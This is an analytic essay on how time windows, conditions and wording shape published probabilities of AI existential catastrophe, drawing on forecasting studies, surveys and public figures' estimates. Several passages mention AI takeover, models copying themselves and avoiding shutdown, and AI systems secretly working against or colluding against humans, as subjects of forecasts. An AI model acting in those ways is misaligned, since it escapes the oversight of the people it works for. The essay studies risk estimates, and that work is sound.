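Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially move either side's views. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and more time. It recruited eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and eleven "sceptical" ones, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

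Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that would keep world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far AI researchers in general disagree, but this section is about how the gap changes with the time window.

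At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, the human population falling by more than half, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
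| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The median sceptic gave a total of 30% for the thousand years, against 40% for the concerned group. (The sceptics' column adds up to about 110% because each entry is a separate median.) The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about the two later periods. The concerned group thought the world was less likely to get through this century intact, but that explains only part of the difference. If nothing bad has happened by 2100, the concerned group's figures imply a risk of about 5% over the next hundred years, compared with about 13% for the sceptics.

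Even the sceptics expected the yearly risk to fall. Their estimates work out at about 0.1 percentage points a year until 2200 and about a quarter of that, or less, in the eight centuries afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues remark that the sceptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years, which is true when the three periods are compared, but the periods differ greatly in length. A constant hazard drawn from the sceptics' answer for this century would have overstated their answer for the millennium.

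The thousand-year question changed the outcome as well as the window, so the longer window alone does not explain why the two groups' estimates are closer. By 2100, the concerned group's figure for existential catastrophe is about 170 times the sceptics', and its figure for the wider set of outcomes is less than five times theirs. Extending the window for the wider set to 3023 lowers the ratio to 1.3. Widening the outcome therefore reduces the ratio more than lengthening the window does. In percentage points, however, widening the outcome increases the gap from 20 to 27, and lengthening the window then reduces it to 10.

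The thousand-year answers cover the wider set of outcomes, so they do not show how likely the sceptics thought extinction was over the longer period. Their 30% could be almost entirely for misery and mass death that humanity survives. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, who otherwise shared the concerned group's views, put extinction at perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes. For someone with that view, the choice of outcome changes the estimate more than most changes of window would.

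### How much of the gap is about timing

Disagreement about when AGI, as most people define it, will arrive explains almost none of the gap between the groups. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 developers would build AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If only such AI could cause an existential catastrophe, conditioning on its being built by 2100 means dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures, which raises the concerned group's estimate from 20% to about 23% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

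Timing matters much more at a later milestone. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long gap. A system that could do 95% of mental tasks might still lack many important ones, as has happened with self-driving cars, and physical skills would probably take longer than mental ones. People might also build powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or because they agreed not to. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. One sceptic said that the risk would look very different over the next few centuries than over this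 century. Metaculus forecasters expected much faster progress, estimating in late 2025 that only about 29 months would separate a weak form of AGI from the first superintelligence.

The sceptics did not expect AI to dominate the world, the situation that most alarms the concerned group, until 350 years after 2100. Their low estimate of the risk by 2100 is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem of how dangerous they would consider AI that did dominate the world. But timing doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups. The concerned participants thought that a sufficiently advanced AI would very probably develop goals that led it to kill people, on purpose or as a side effect. The sceptics granted that this was possible but saw no compelling reason to think such goals more likely than others. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society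 would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues did not work out how much of the gap each disagreement accounts for. Asking both groups for their estimates of the risk given AI domination by 2100 would have come closer to separating the effect of timing from the other disagreements, though the sceptics would then have been answering about a future they thought very unlikely.

The researchers measured how much the gap between sceptics and the concerned group would close if people learned the answers to questions about events up to 2030. The question that would close it most was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk by 2100 from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a yes only 1% likely. A no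 would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to just under 23%. Learning the answer would be expected to remove about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents.

Some conditions raised some participants' estimates and lowered others'. Participants also estimated the risk by 2100 on the assumption that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought the risk would then be higher, eight thought it would be lower and four saw no difference. Those who raised their estimates took such growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Those who lowered them also associated it with powerful AI, but took it as a sign that people could control that AI well enough to profit from it.

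### Samotsvety's 25% and 38%

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group whose members built strong records on public forecasting sites. In September 2022, it published forecasts from eleven members on two questions about AI catastrophe (Samotsvety 2022). Their combined forecasts were 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and 38% for an existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070. To combine the forecasts, the group dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest.

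The condition may not explain all of the 13-point difference, because the two questions differ in three other ways. The 38% has no deadline for the catastrophe. It also covers any existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse, whereas the 25% covers only misaligned takeover, and the author calls this a "non-negligible consideration" in a footnote. Finally, the 25% is conditional on no catastrophe striking before AI of the kind Carlsmith described exists.

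The group gave AGI a 73% chance of arriving by 2100. If takeover could happen only after AGI, an unconditional 25% would imply about 34% given AGI by 2100. The forecasters' answers are therefore fairly consistent, although the earlier arrival, the missing deadline and the wider outcome should all raise the figure and together would add only four points. Some forecasters may have judged, as Bostrom's transition view would suggest, that any catastrophe would come soon after AGI.

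Five of the eleven had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, the movement where much of the concern about AI risk developed, before they joined the group. Their combined figures were lower, at 14% for the first question and 23% for the second, but the proportional increase was similar. Among all eleven, answers ranged from 3% to 91.5% on the first question and from 4% to 98% on the second. The changes in window, condition and outcome together raised the group's figure by half, while the highest individual answer to each question was more than twenty times the lowest.

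### A hundred years, or no limit

AI Impacts ran a large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. One question, which had no time limit, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to existential catastrophe as defined here. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version added the words "within the next 100 years". Its mean was 14.4%, as cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and its median was also 5%.

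Taken literally, these answers imply that about nine-tenths of the total risk from AI falls in the first century. But the two versions went to different respondents, so nobody had to make their answers consistent. The difference between the means is small enough that chance differences between the two groups could account for much of it. The medians are even less informative, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If a quarter of the researchers had cut their answers from 20% to 15% on seeing the words "100 years", the median would still have been 5%.

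Some other questions in the survey were conditional. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He declined after reading the questions, and in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* he objects that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task. The complaint is fair against anyone who quotes the answers as unconditional forecasts, since a researcher who doubts that such machines will ever exist has to answer as if they did. But it is not a reason to avoid conditional questions, and it does not apply to the two questions quoted above, which concern future advances in AI without assuming how far they will go.

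The organisers of a public event at Harvard later put an adapted version of the question to their audience, with a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Before the event the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. The added word may have worked as a condition, leading people to imagine that nobody would hold AI back. But the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists all of these as likely reasons for the difference, and the data can't separate their effects.

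Different time windows are one explanation people give when two surveys disagree. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reported a 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on AI risk. A commenter wondered why its averages differed from earlier estimates by people at many of the same organisations. One possible reason the commenter gave was that the earlier estimates often covered only the next hundred years, and that the people who made them might have thought transformative AI unlikely to arrive in that time. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would have required asking the same 44 people for a hundred-year estimate too.

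### Do people take in the window at all?

A less flattering explanation for answers that barely change with the window is that people don't think about its length. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, expected this of the volunteers in a forecasting tournament on world politics that Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Kahneman thought that people asked whether Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within some number of months would instead answer an easier question, how shaky the regime looked, which doesn't depend on the number of months.

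Mellers tested the idea by varying the period. Ordinary forecasters gave the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six. The superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

If the danger to Assad had been the same in both halves of the six months, a 40% chance over three months would have meant 64% over six, and 15% would have meant 28%. The superforecasters' answers came close to this. The ordinary forecasters' answers make sense only if Assad was in grave danger for the first three months and almost none for the next three, and there is no obvious reason for a civil war to follow that pattern.

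With AI, there is a reason someone might give the same probability for different time windows. Daniel gives 10% for 2040, for 2100 and for "ever" because he thinks the danger lies in five particular years. An inattentive person with a general feeling that AI is "about 10%" dangerous would give the same three answers. A reader can't tell the two people apart from their answers alone, which matters because only Daniel's 10% can be used in a calculation about 2040.

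One way to tell them apart is to ask about the years after the window closes. Daniel will say zero for 2041 to 2100, and the inattentive person may well say 10% again. The thousand-year survey in *Roots of Disagreement* did something like this by covering each period separately. The concerned forecasters gave 35% for the years before 2100, then 3% and 1% for the two later periods. They were asked directly about the later centuries and had spent weeks on the subject, so the small numbers probably reflect a real belief that the danger comes early.

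That result helps interpret the AI Impacts survey. The concerned forecasters put nearly nine-tenths of their thousand-year risk before 2100, and the researchers' two means imply about the same share for the next hundred years, so a share this high is not absurd. The sceptics put only about a quarter of their risk before 2100, and plenty of AI researchers are sceptical. But a mean depends mostly on the people with high estimates, so the researchers' means should be closer to the concerned group's answers than to the sceptics'. On this reading, the researchers with high estimates took the time limit into account and thought it excluded little of the risk.

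Other answers in the same survey count against that charitable reading. The researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of all occupations being fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. If changing the question from tasks to jobs moved their answers that far, respondents may not have weighed a time limit carefully either. If they meant the later date, nearly half the chance of full automation fell outside the next hundred years. In that case, a researcher who thought the danger would begin only with full automation should have given a much lower figure for the next hundred years than for all time.

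The tournament's participants noticed the dates, since their estimates rose from 0.0001% for 2030 to 0.38% for 2100. But the form asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100 together, so even someone with no view about timing could see that the last number should be the largest. This makes it hard to know whether the 0.03% for 2050 came from a view of how AI would develop or from picking a sensible number between the other two. Asking separate groups about one date each would remove this prompt, and comparing their answers with those of a group that saw all three dates would show how much of the adjustment came from the format.

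Forecasting platforms also tend to present the periods side by side. The Metaculus forecasts of risk by AGI's arrival date appear as rows of a single question, so forecasters will almost certainly notice that the period changes. They won't learn from the outcome, though, because the question is due to resolve in 2125. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook also has forecasts for two dates, but Harford reports only upper limits, so the actual forecasts could differ by much more or much less than a factor of ten.

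Superforecasters did better than others on the Assad questions, but that does not guarantee that they judge longer windows well. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Forecasters who give the same probability for three months and six months can find out within the year that something is wrong, but nobody has ever found out whether their figure for 2100 was too close to their figure for 2050.

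## Reading and comparing the figures of well-known people

Journalists often set one person's P(doom) beside another's. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* contrasts Yann LeCun, one of the "three godfathers of AI", at below 0.01%, with Yampolskiy at 99.999999%. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* compares Yampolskiy at 99.9% with Musk at 20% and calls Musk "seemingly optimistic". Most readers will conclude that one man thinks AI is far more dangerous than the other does. Their reasoning has four steps:

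1. A puts P(doom) at 10%.
2. B puts P(doom) at 90%.
3. Both figures concern the same event, over the same period and under the same condition.
4. So A and B disagree about how dangerous AI is.

People rarely state the third step, and with well-known people it is often false or impossible to check.

The first two steps can also be unreliable. Lists of P(doom) figures put Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, at 10–90%. But *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows that the range came from his interviewer. The interviewer guessed that his own figure was between 10% and 90%, and Leike answered that he would probably give the same range. The page also corrects Hinton's claim that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident, a level it calls "insane".

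Even when the third step is true, the fourth doesn't always follow. A and B might both estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, without assuming anything. If both are certain that AGI would be fatal, but A gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and B gives it 90%, their figures will be 10% and 90%. They agree about how dangerous AGI is and disagree only about how likely it is to arrive by then. The conclusion is safer when both figures assume that AGI is built.

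### Twelve entries from an online table

The online table that lists Legg at 5–50% covers 39 people, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% to Yampolskiy. It has columns for the figure and the date, but none for the time horizon or the condition. Footnotes give one or the other for six people. Many of the original statements are in collections of quotations, such as *AI Industry Leaders* by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk. For twelve of the 39 people, the table below uses the original wording where it is available.

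| Person | Figure and event | Window | Condition | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10%, AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Not stated | September 2026 |
| Elon Musk | 10–20%, annihilation | 5 to 10 years | Not stated | March 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, extinction; above 50% on his own judgement alone | 30 years in one account, otherwise not stated | Not stated | June 2024 |
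| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% to 99.999999% | Next 100 years | Not stated | 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | 46%, humanity's future irreversibly damaged | Ten years from powerful AI | Unclear | April 2023 |
| Shane Legg | 5–50%, extinction | One year from roughly human-level AI | Human-level AI, perhaps "badly done" | 2011 |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | Not stated | Superintelligence is built | October 2026 |
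| Yoshua Bengio | 20%, "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | Not stated | July 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | 25%, things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | September 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70%, "AI doom" | Not stated | Not stated | 2023 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Not stated | Not stated | April 2024 or earlier |

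Six of the twelve give a time window, if we count Hinton, and only Hubinger's and Musk's windows cover roughly the same calendar years. Legg and Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, clearly assume different conditions. Hubinger and Musk gave a period but no condition, so the natural reading is that their figures are unconditional. There is no natural reading of the figures that came with neither a period nor a condition.

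Well-known people seldom give a time period for their estimates unless asked, and interviewers seldom ask. Musk gave his because Senator Ted Cruz asked, "On what timeframe?" Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, is unusual in having mentioned the time period without being asked. He put his P(doom) at 50% "given an undefined time period", but the online table lists only the 50%.

The dates are also unreliable. The table dates Legg's answer to 23 May 2025, fourteen years after he gave it, because that was the day somebody looked up the interview. In January 2025 Legg said he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about three years. A reader who trusted the table's date might multiply this by his 5–50% and conclude that Legg saw a 2.5–25% chance of extinction by about 2029, a view he may never have held. Ord's 10% was published in his 2020 book but has the date of a 2023 news article.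 Amodei's entry combines two statements, listing 10–25% with only the later date. In October 2023 he gave 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and in September 2025 he gave 25% for things going "really, really badly".

The date of an estimate matters because people change their minds. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Comparing his 2021 figure with someone else's 2023 figure would therefore reveal little about whether they disagreed.

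Hinton's two figures differ because he adjusted one for other people's opinions, not because of their time windows or conditions. In June 2024 he said that he thought the risk was above 50% but didn't give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. His 10–20% figure allows for their opinions, so comparing it with someone else's unadjusted estimate would understate how worried his own reasoning makes him. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports the lower figure as the chance of extinction "within the next three decades", while Axios gives no time window.

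### The people quoted beside Hubinger

When Hubinger's estimate made the news in September 2026, Axios wrote that some of the most influential people in AI had held his position for years, and cited Hinton, Musk and Amodei. This is about right for Musk, whose window is also ten years or less. For Hinton, it depends on when he expects the danger. A 10–20% risk spread evenly over thirty years is about 3.5–7% in the first ten, well below Hubinger's figure. If Hinton thinks most of the risk comes in the next decade, he and Hubinger roughly agree. Amodei gave no period for his 25% and described a vaguer event, so his estimate can't be used to confirm or contradict Hubinger's.

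Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan called the 10% "close to the one Hubinger cited". The numbers are close, but Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is more pessimistic because it covers only the period up to 2036, while the survey figure has no deadline.

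The survey's figure for extinction from losing control of AI is also higher than its figure for extinction from AI by any route. The true probability can't be higher, because the second category includes the first. The wording may explain the mismatch, but it is still a reason not to treat the 10% as a firm reference point.

Hubinger was responding to Coxon, who wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarised both warnings as a danger to humanity "this decade". That matches Coxon's time frame, but Hubinger's is ten years, more than twice as long. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out the difference. It also reported that Hubinger considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that could become far more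 capable by repeatedly improving themselves.

That clarification helps in comparing him with Irving, who gives 50% if superintelligence is built. If nearly all of Hubinger's risk comes from superintelligence, his figure given superintelligence depends on how likely he thinks superintelligence is within ten years. If he thinks the chance is 20%, his "above 10%" becomes "above 50%", and he is at least as worried as Irving. If he thinks it is 90%, his figure becomes "above 11%", and Irving may be more than four times as worried. The two published figures aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

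### Scott Alexander's list

The blogger Scott Alexander's list in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2023) has the same problem. He used it to show how much estimates vary even among people who take AI risk seriously.

| Person or group | Alexander's figure |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine learning researcher | 5–10% |
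| Paul Christiano | 10–20% |
| Average person working on AI alignment | About 30% |
| Scott Alexander | About 33% |
| Eli Lifland | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, on "a somewhat related question" | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 90% |

None of these figures has a time window or a condition. Alexander introduces them with a remark about "the risk of human extinction". The podcast version of the post, released later that month (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), has only "the risk" in the same sentence. The figures are the same in both, so somebody seems to have made the event more specific without revising the numbers.

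Several rows are hard to interpret without knowing which event was being estimated. Lifland's September 2022 thread puts existential catastrophe at about 50% with no deadline, but his figure here is 35%. He might have become more optimistic, or been thinking only of extinction, or had a deadline in mind. The researchers' 5–10% appears to combine the survey's two medians, which answered different questions. Karnofsky's estimates concerned an AI takeover in a world where transformative AI arrives very soon. Alexander fairly labelled them "somewhat related", but people who copy a list tend to leave out such warnings. Aaronson later gave 5–50% "depending on the definition of doom", counting every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI helps to cause it, so the difference from his 2% here is not good evidence that he had become far more worried.

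Alexander's own 33% estimate also has no stated time window. He thought humanity would more likely survive, "at least for a little while". He asked readers to imagine AI as capable as the greatest human geniuses in the 2030s, and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s. If he held to those dates, his figure for 2035 would be close to zero, and someone who gave 5% by 2035 would be more worried than he was about the twelve years to 2035.

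### Christiano's 50%

In the spring of 2023, Christiano said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. On 3 May, The Independent's headline reported a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom", leaving out the time frame. The same day, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported Christiano's estimate of a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Anyone who saw both headlines might have thought that one was wrong or that he had changed his mind within a day.

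He had already explained the difference. On 27 April he published estimates, partly because people had misread the numbers he gave on the podcast. In the comments, he added estimates for a world where no one tries to prevent a takeover.

| Event | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| – through systems that humans build | 15% |
| – through later systems that AI builds | 7% |
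| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Takeover by systems that humans build, if nobody tries to prevent it | 50% |
| Eventual takeover, if nobody ever tries and nothing else goes wrong | 80–90% |

Christiano defined powerful AI as AI able to make human labour obsolete. His 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments made during very rapid change. The podcast's 50/50 is evidently this 46%. He asked readers not to take the numbers as precise, since he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

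The online table lists Christiano at 50%, with a footnote explaining the event and the time window. Alexander's list had him at 10–20%, close to his later figures for takeover and for most humans dying. Both figures reflected something he believed, but they describe different events. Much of his 46% estimate covers futures in which most people survive. One commenter, whose own figure was 80–90%, wrote that he had thought Christiano was nearer 20% than 50%. He found that their views were closer than he had supposed, though neither had changed his mind.

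Another commenter answered in the same format, which allows a better comparison. He gave 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for things going fine, and 33% for a future that fitted none of his categories. As stated, his figures are close to Christiano's on takeover (24% and 22%) but lower on doom (31% and 46%). Christiano, however, set nothing aside for the unforeseen. If we assume that the future fits the commenter's categories, his figures rise by half, to 36% for takeover and 46% for doom, which matches Christiano on doom but is higher on takeover. On either reading, the commenter sees much less risk of doom without a takeover than Christiano does, which is how he described the difference himself.

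In a third exchange, one commenter put the chance of doom above 95% if governance proved ineffective. Christiano replied that he put the chance of takeover at perhaps 50% with no policy effort at all, compared with 22% with realistic efforts. He then corrected the 22% to 15%, since the 50% was for takeover by systems that humans build. He took the gap between 50% and 95% as a sign of real disagreement, because he had been "so far unpersuaded" that takeover was a very strong default.

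The commenter then clarified that his condition was that people do try, but that whatever they try turns out to be insufficient. This condition nearly implies doom, because measures too weak to prevent doom will usually be followed by it. Even someone who thought alignment quite easy could therefore accept the 95%. The two men still disagreed, since the commenter thought superintelligence would be dramatically harder to align than to build, but comparing 95% with 50% exaggerated their disagreement. Christiano himself doubted that the idea of a world with "no effort" was fully coherent.

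In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (September 2026) estimated a 4% chance over the next year, and a 15% chance over the next three years, of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control caused by a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. His 2023 estimate of takeover by systems that humans build was also 15%, but it had no calendar deadline. He now assigns about as much risk to the period up to September 2029 as he once assigned to the whole period before human mental work becomes obsolete. One commenter described the statement as stark compared with his earlier writing.

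The new figures also imply that the annual risk rises after the first year, since a constant 4% a year would total about 11.5% over three years, not 15%. But Christiano warned that the numbers did not come from a model that produces stable estimates, and this gap may be smaller than the day-to-day variation in his estimates.

Christiano's 15% over three years is for a loss of control, which people could survive, while Hubinger's "above 10%" over ten years is for AI killing everyone. In 2023 Christiano expected most humans to die in about half of takeovers. If he still thinks so, his 15% includes about 7.5% for mass death over three years. He would then probably be more worried than Hubinger about the next three years, but the figures don't show who is more worried about the full ten.

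### How Bengio reached 20%

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told an interviewer in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His estimate had several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI itself, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

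Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate to 20%. Perhaps he thought people might fight off some large-scale attacks. If all of the 20% comes from the half of futures in which human-level AI arrives by 2033, his risk given human-level AI by then is 40%. That is much closer to Irving's 50%, although Irving's estimate is conditional on superintelligence, which is more advanced than human-level AI.

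The calculation suggests that Bengio's figure has a rough deadline, even though he didn't state one. A future in which human-level AI arrives in 2040 is in the half that his 50% excludes. He may have thought such a late arrival would be safe, but more likely he was not considering it. In that case, his estimate for all time would probably be higher than 20%.

If we know the inputs, we can also see what should change the figure. If Bengio came to think human-level AI by 2033 was 90% likely, and changed nothing else, his 20% would become 36%, though he, like Farah, would think AI no more dangerous than before. The full headline of a later TNW report, *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, adds "within a decade". It includes the time window that most reports leave out, but no probability.

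### How much windows and conditions can explain

Differences in time horizon and conditions can explain some of the gaps between these figures, but not the gap between the extremes. Dividing an unconditional figure by the chance that AGI arrives within its time horizon gives the figure conditional on AGI. The 2026 expert panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, so this multiplies a "by 2100" figure by 1.25. An estimate of 10% becomes 12.5%, and one of 40% becomes 50%.

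The factor is larger for nearer dates. The panel puts the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, which gives factors of 2.5 and 5. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2030 would use a factor of 20, so a 1% risk of catastrophe by 2030 could correspond to a 20% risk given AGI by then. Two people who give 1% and 20% for the near future may therefore agree about the danger if only the second is assuming AGI, but they almost certainly disagree if their figures are for the whole century.

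The figures of LeCun (below 0.01%) and Yudkowsky (above 95%) are the hardest to reconcile, since they differ by a factor of more than 9,500. Multiplying LeCun's figure by 1.25 raises it to 0.0125%, which closes about a fortieth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. For conditioning alone to reconcile the two, LeCun would have to think AGI has less than about a one-in-9,500 chance of ever arriving, an odd belief for someone who works on AI. The claim in Yudkowsky's book assumes that people build superintelligence with methods like today's. If his 95% carried the same condition and he thought this only 50% likely, that route to catastrophe would contribute about 47%, still more than 4,700 times LeCun's figure.

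Different time horizons don't reconcile LeCun's and Yudkowsky's figures either. If LeCun's 0.01% covered only the next ten years, and the annual risk stayed constant after that, the cumulative risk would take about 300,000 years to reach Yudkowsky's 95%. Nobody reads Yudkowsky's estimate as covering a period that long.

According to the online table, LeCun thought doom less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Asteroids are a state risk, so the chance of one wiping us out grows with the length of the window. This makes LeCun's comparison a much bolder claim about the next ten years than about the next million. His figure of 0.01% equals Ord's estimate for all natural risks together over a century, so he may have had roughly a century in mind, though this is a guess.

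Yampolskiy and Musk, whom Windows Central compared, seem to disagree even after allowing for their different time horizons. Yampolskiy's 99.9% covers a hundred years and Musk's 20% covers ten. If the danger were the same every year, Yampolskiy's figure would imply about 50% for the first decade and Musk's would imply 89% over a hundred years, so the two would be much closer than they look. But Musk's other statements don't support that assumption. In February 2025 he said that a good outcome was about 80% likely and that there was "only 20% chance of annihilation". These add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a catastrophe in later decades. Like Daniel, Musk seems to believe that the danger passes.

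For pairs in the middle of the range, whether different conditions can explain the gap depends on how likely each person thinks AGI is to arrive. Amodei's 25% and Kokotajlo's 70% would match if Amodei's figure were unconditional, Kokotajlo's were conditional on AGI, and Amodei thought AGI only about 36% likely to arrive. That would be a surprisingly low estimate from the head of a company that is trying to build more capable AI every few months. They more likely disagree about the danger, or use "really, really badly" and "doom" for different events.

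Alexander's account of why people disagree supports the view that most of the spread is real. He lists six questions that separate optimists from pessimists:

- whether AI systems will pursue a single goal coherently while they are still too weak to kill everyone
- whether AI systems will side with each other or with humans
- how easily people can check an AI's solution to the alignment problem
- how easily an AI could invent a superweapon
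- whether abilities will improve gradually or jump
- how people will react if they catch a few AI systems secretly working against them

None of these is about whether or when AGI will arrive. That could be because Alexander was writing for people who already took powerful AI seriously. A list of reasons why LeCun disagrees with Yudkowsky might start with different questions.

Some conditions change the figures more than conditioning on AGI does. Christiano's 15% for takeover by systems that humans build more than triples, to 50%, if nobody tries to prevent it. Hendrycks said in July 2023 that without much international coordination, extinction would be "more likely than not". He later gave a figure above 80% with no condition. If both estimates reflect the same beliefs, and coordination reduces the risk, his figure without coordination must also be above 80%, which is considerably stronger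 than "more likely than not".

*If Anyone Builds It* objects to a single P(doom) partly because a high figure can mean either that a person thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or that they think it could but won't. Low figures are ambiguous too. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said in June 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but that he was optimistic because a high P(doom) would lead humanity to work together to lower it. A pessimist who expects no such effort could agree with him about how dangerous AI is and still give a much higher figure.

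## Which figure answers which question

Farah gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. She can truthfully put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% in the ten years after AGI, if it arrives. Without assuming that it arrives, she can also put the risk at about 6% by 2050 or just under 16% by 2100. A minister, someone saving for retirement and a research funder might all ask her how worried to be, but each needs a different number, and she hasn't yet worked out the one the funder needs.

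### Whether to build superintelligence

Anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence, or whether to let others build it, needs an estimate of the risk if it is built. An unconditional figure includes a guess about what they will decide. Suppose a company asks a minister for a licence to build superintelligence, and her adviser tells her that P(doom) is 4%. He thinks the risk is 40% if anybody builds it, but sees only a 10% chance that anybody will, mainly because he expects her to refuse. If she finds 4% tolerable and grants the licence, and the company goes ahead, the risk by his own estimate is 40%.

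The figure must describe what building superintelligence would cause, which can differ from what its arrival would reveal about the world. It also has to count catastrophes long after the launch, since the minister's decision would have caused those too. She also needs to know what would happen if she refused. If her refusal would stop everyone, no one would build superintelligence, and she would avoid the full 40% risk. But if a less careful foreign company would then build one with 60% probability and a 50% risk of catastrophe, refusing would only lower the risk from 40% to 30%.

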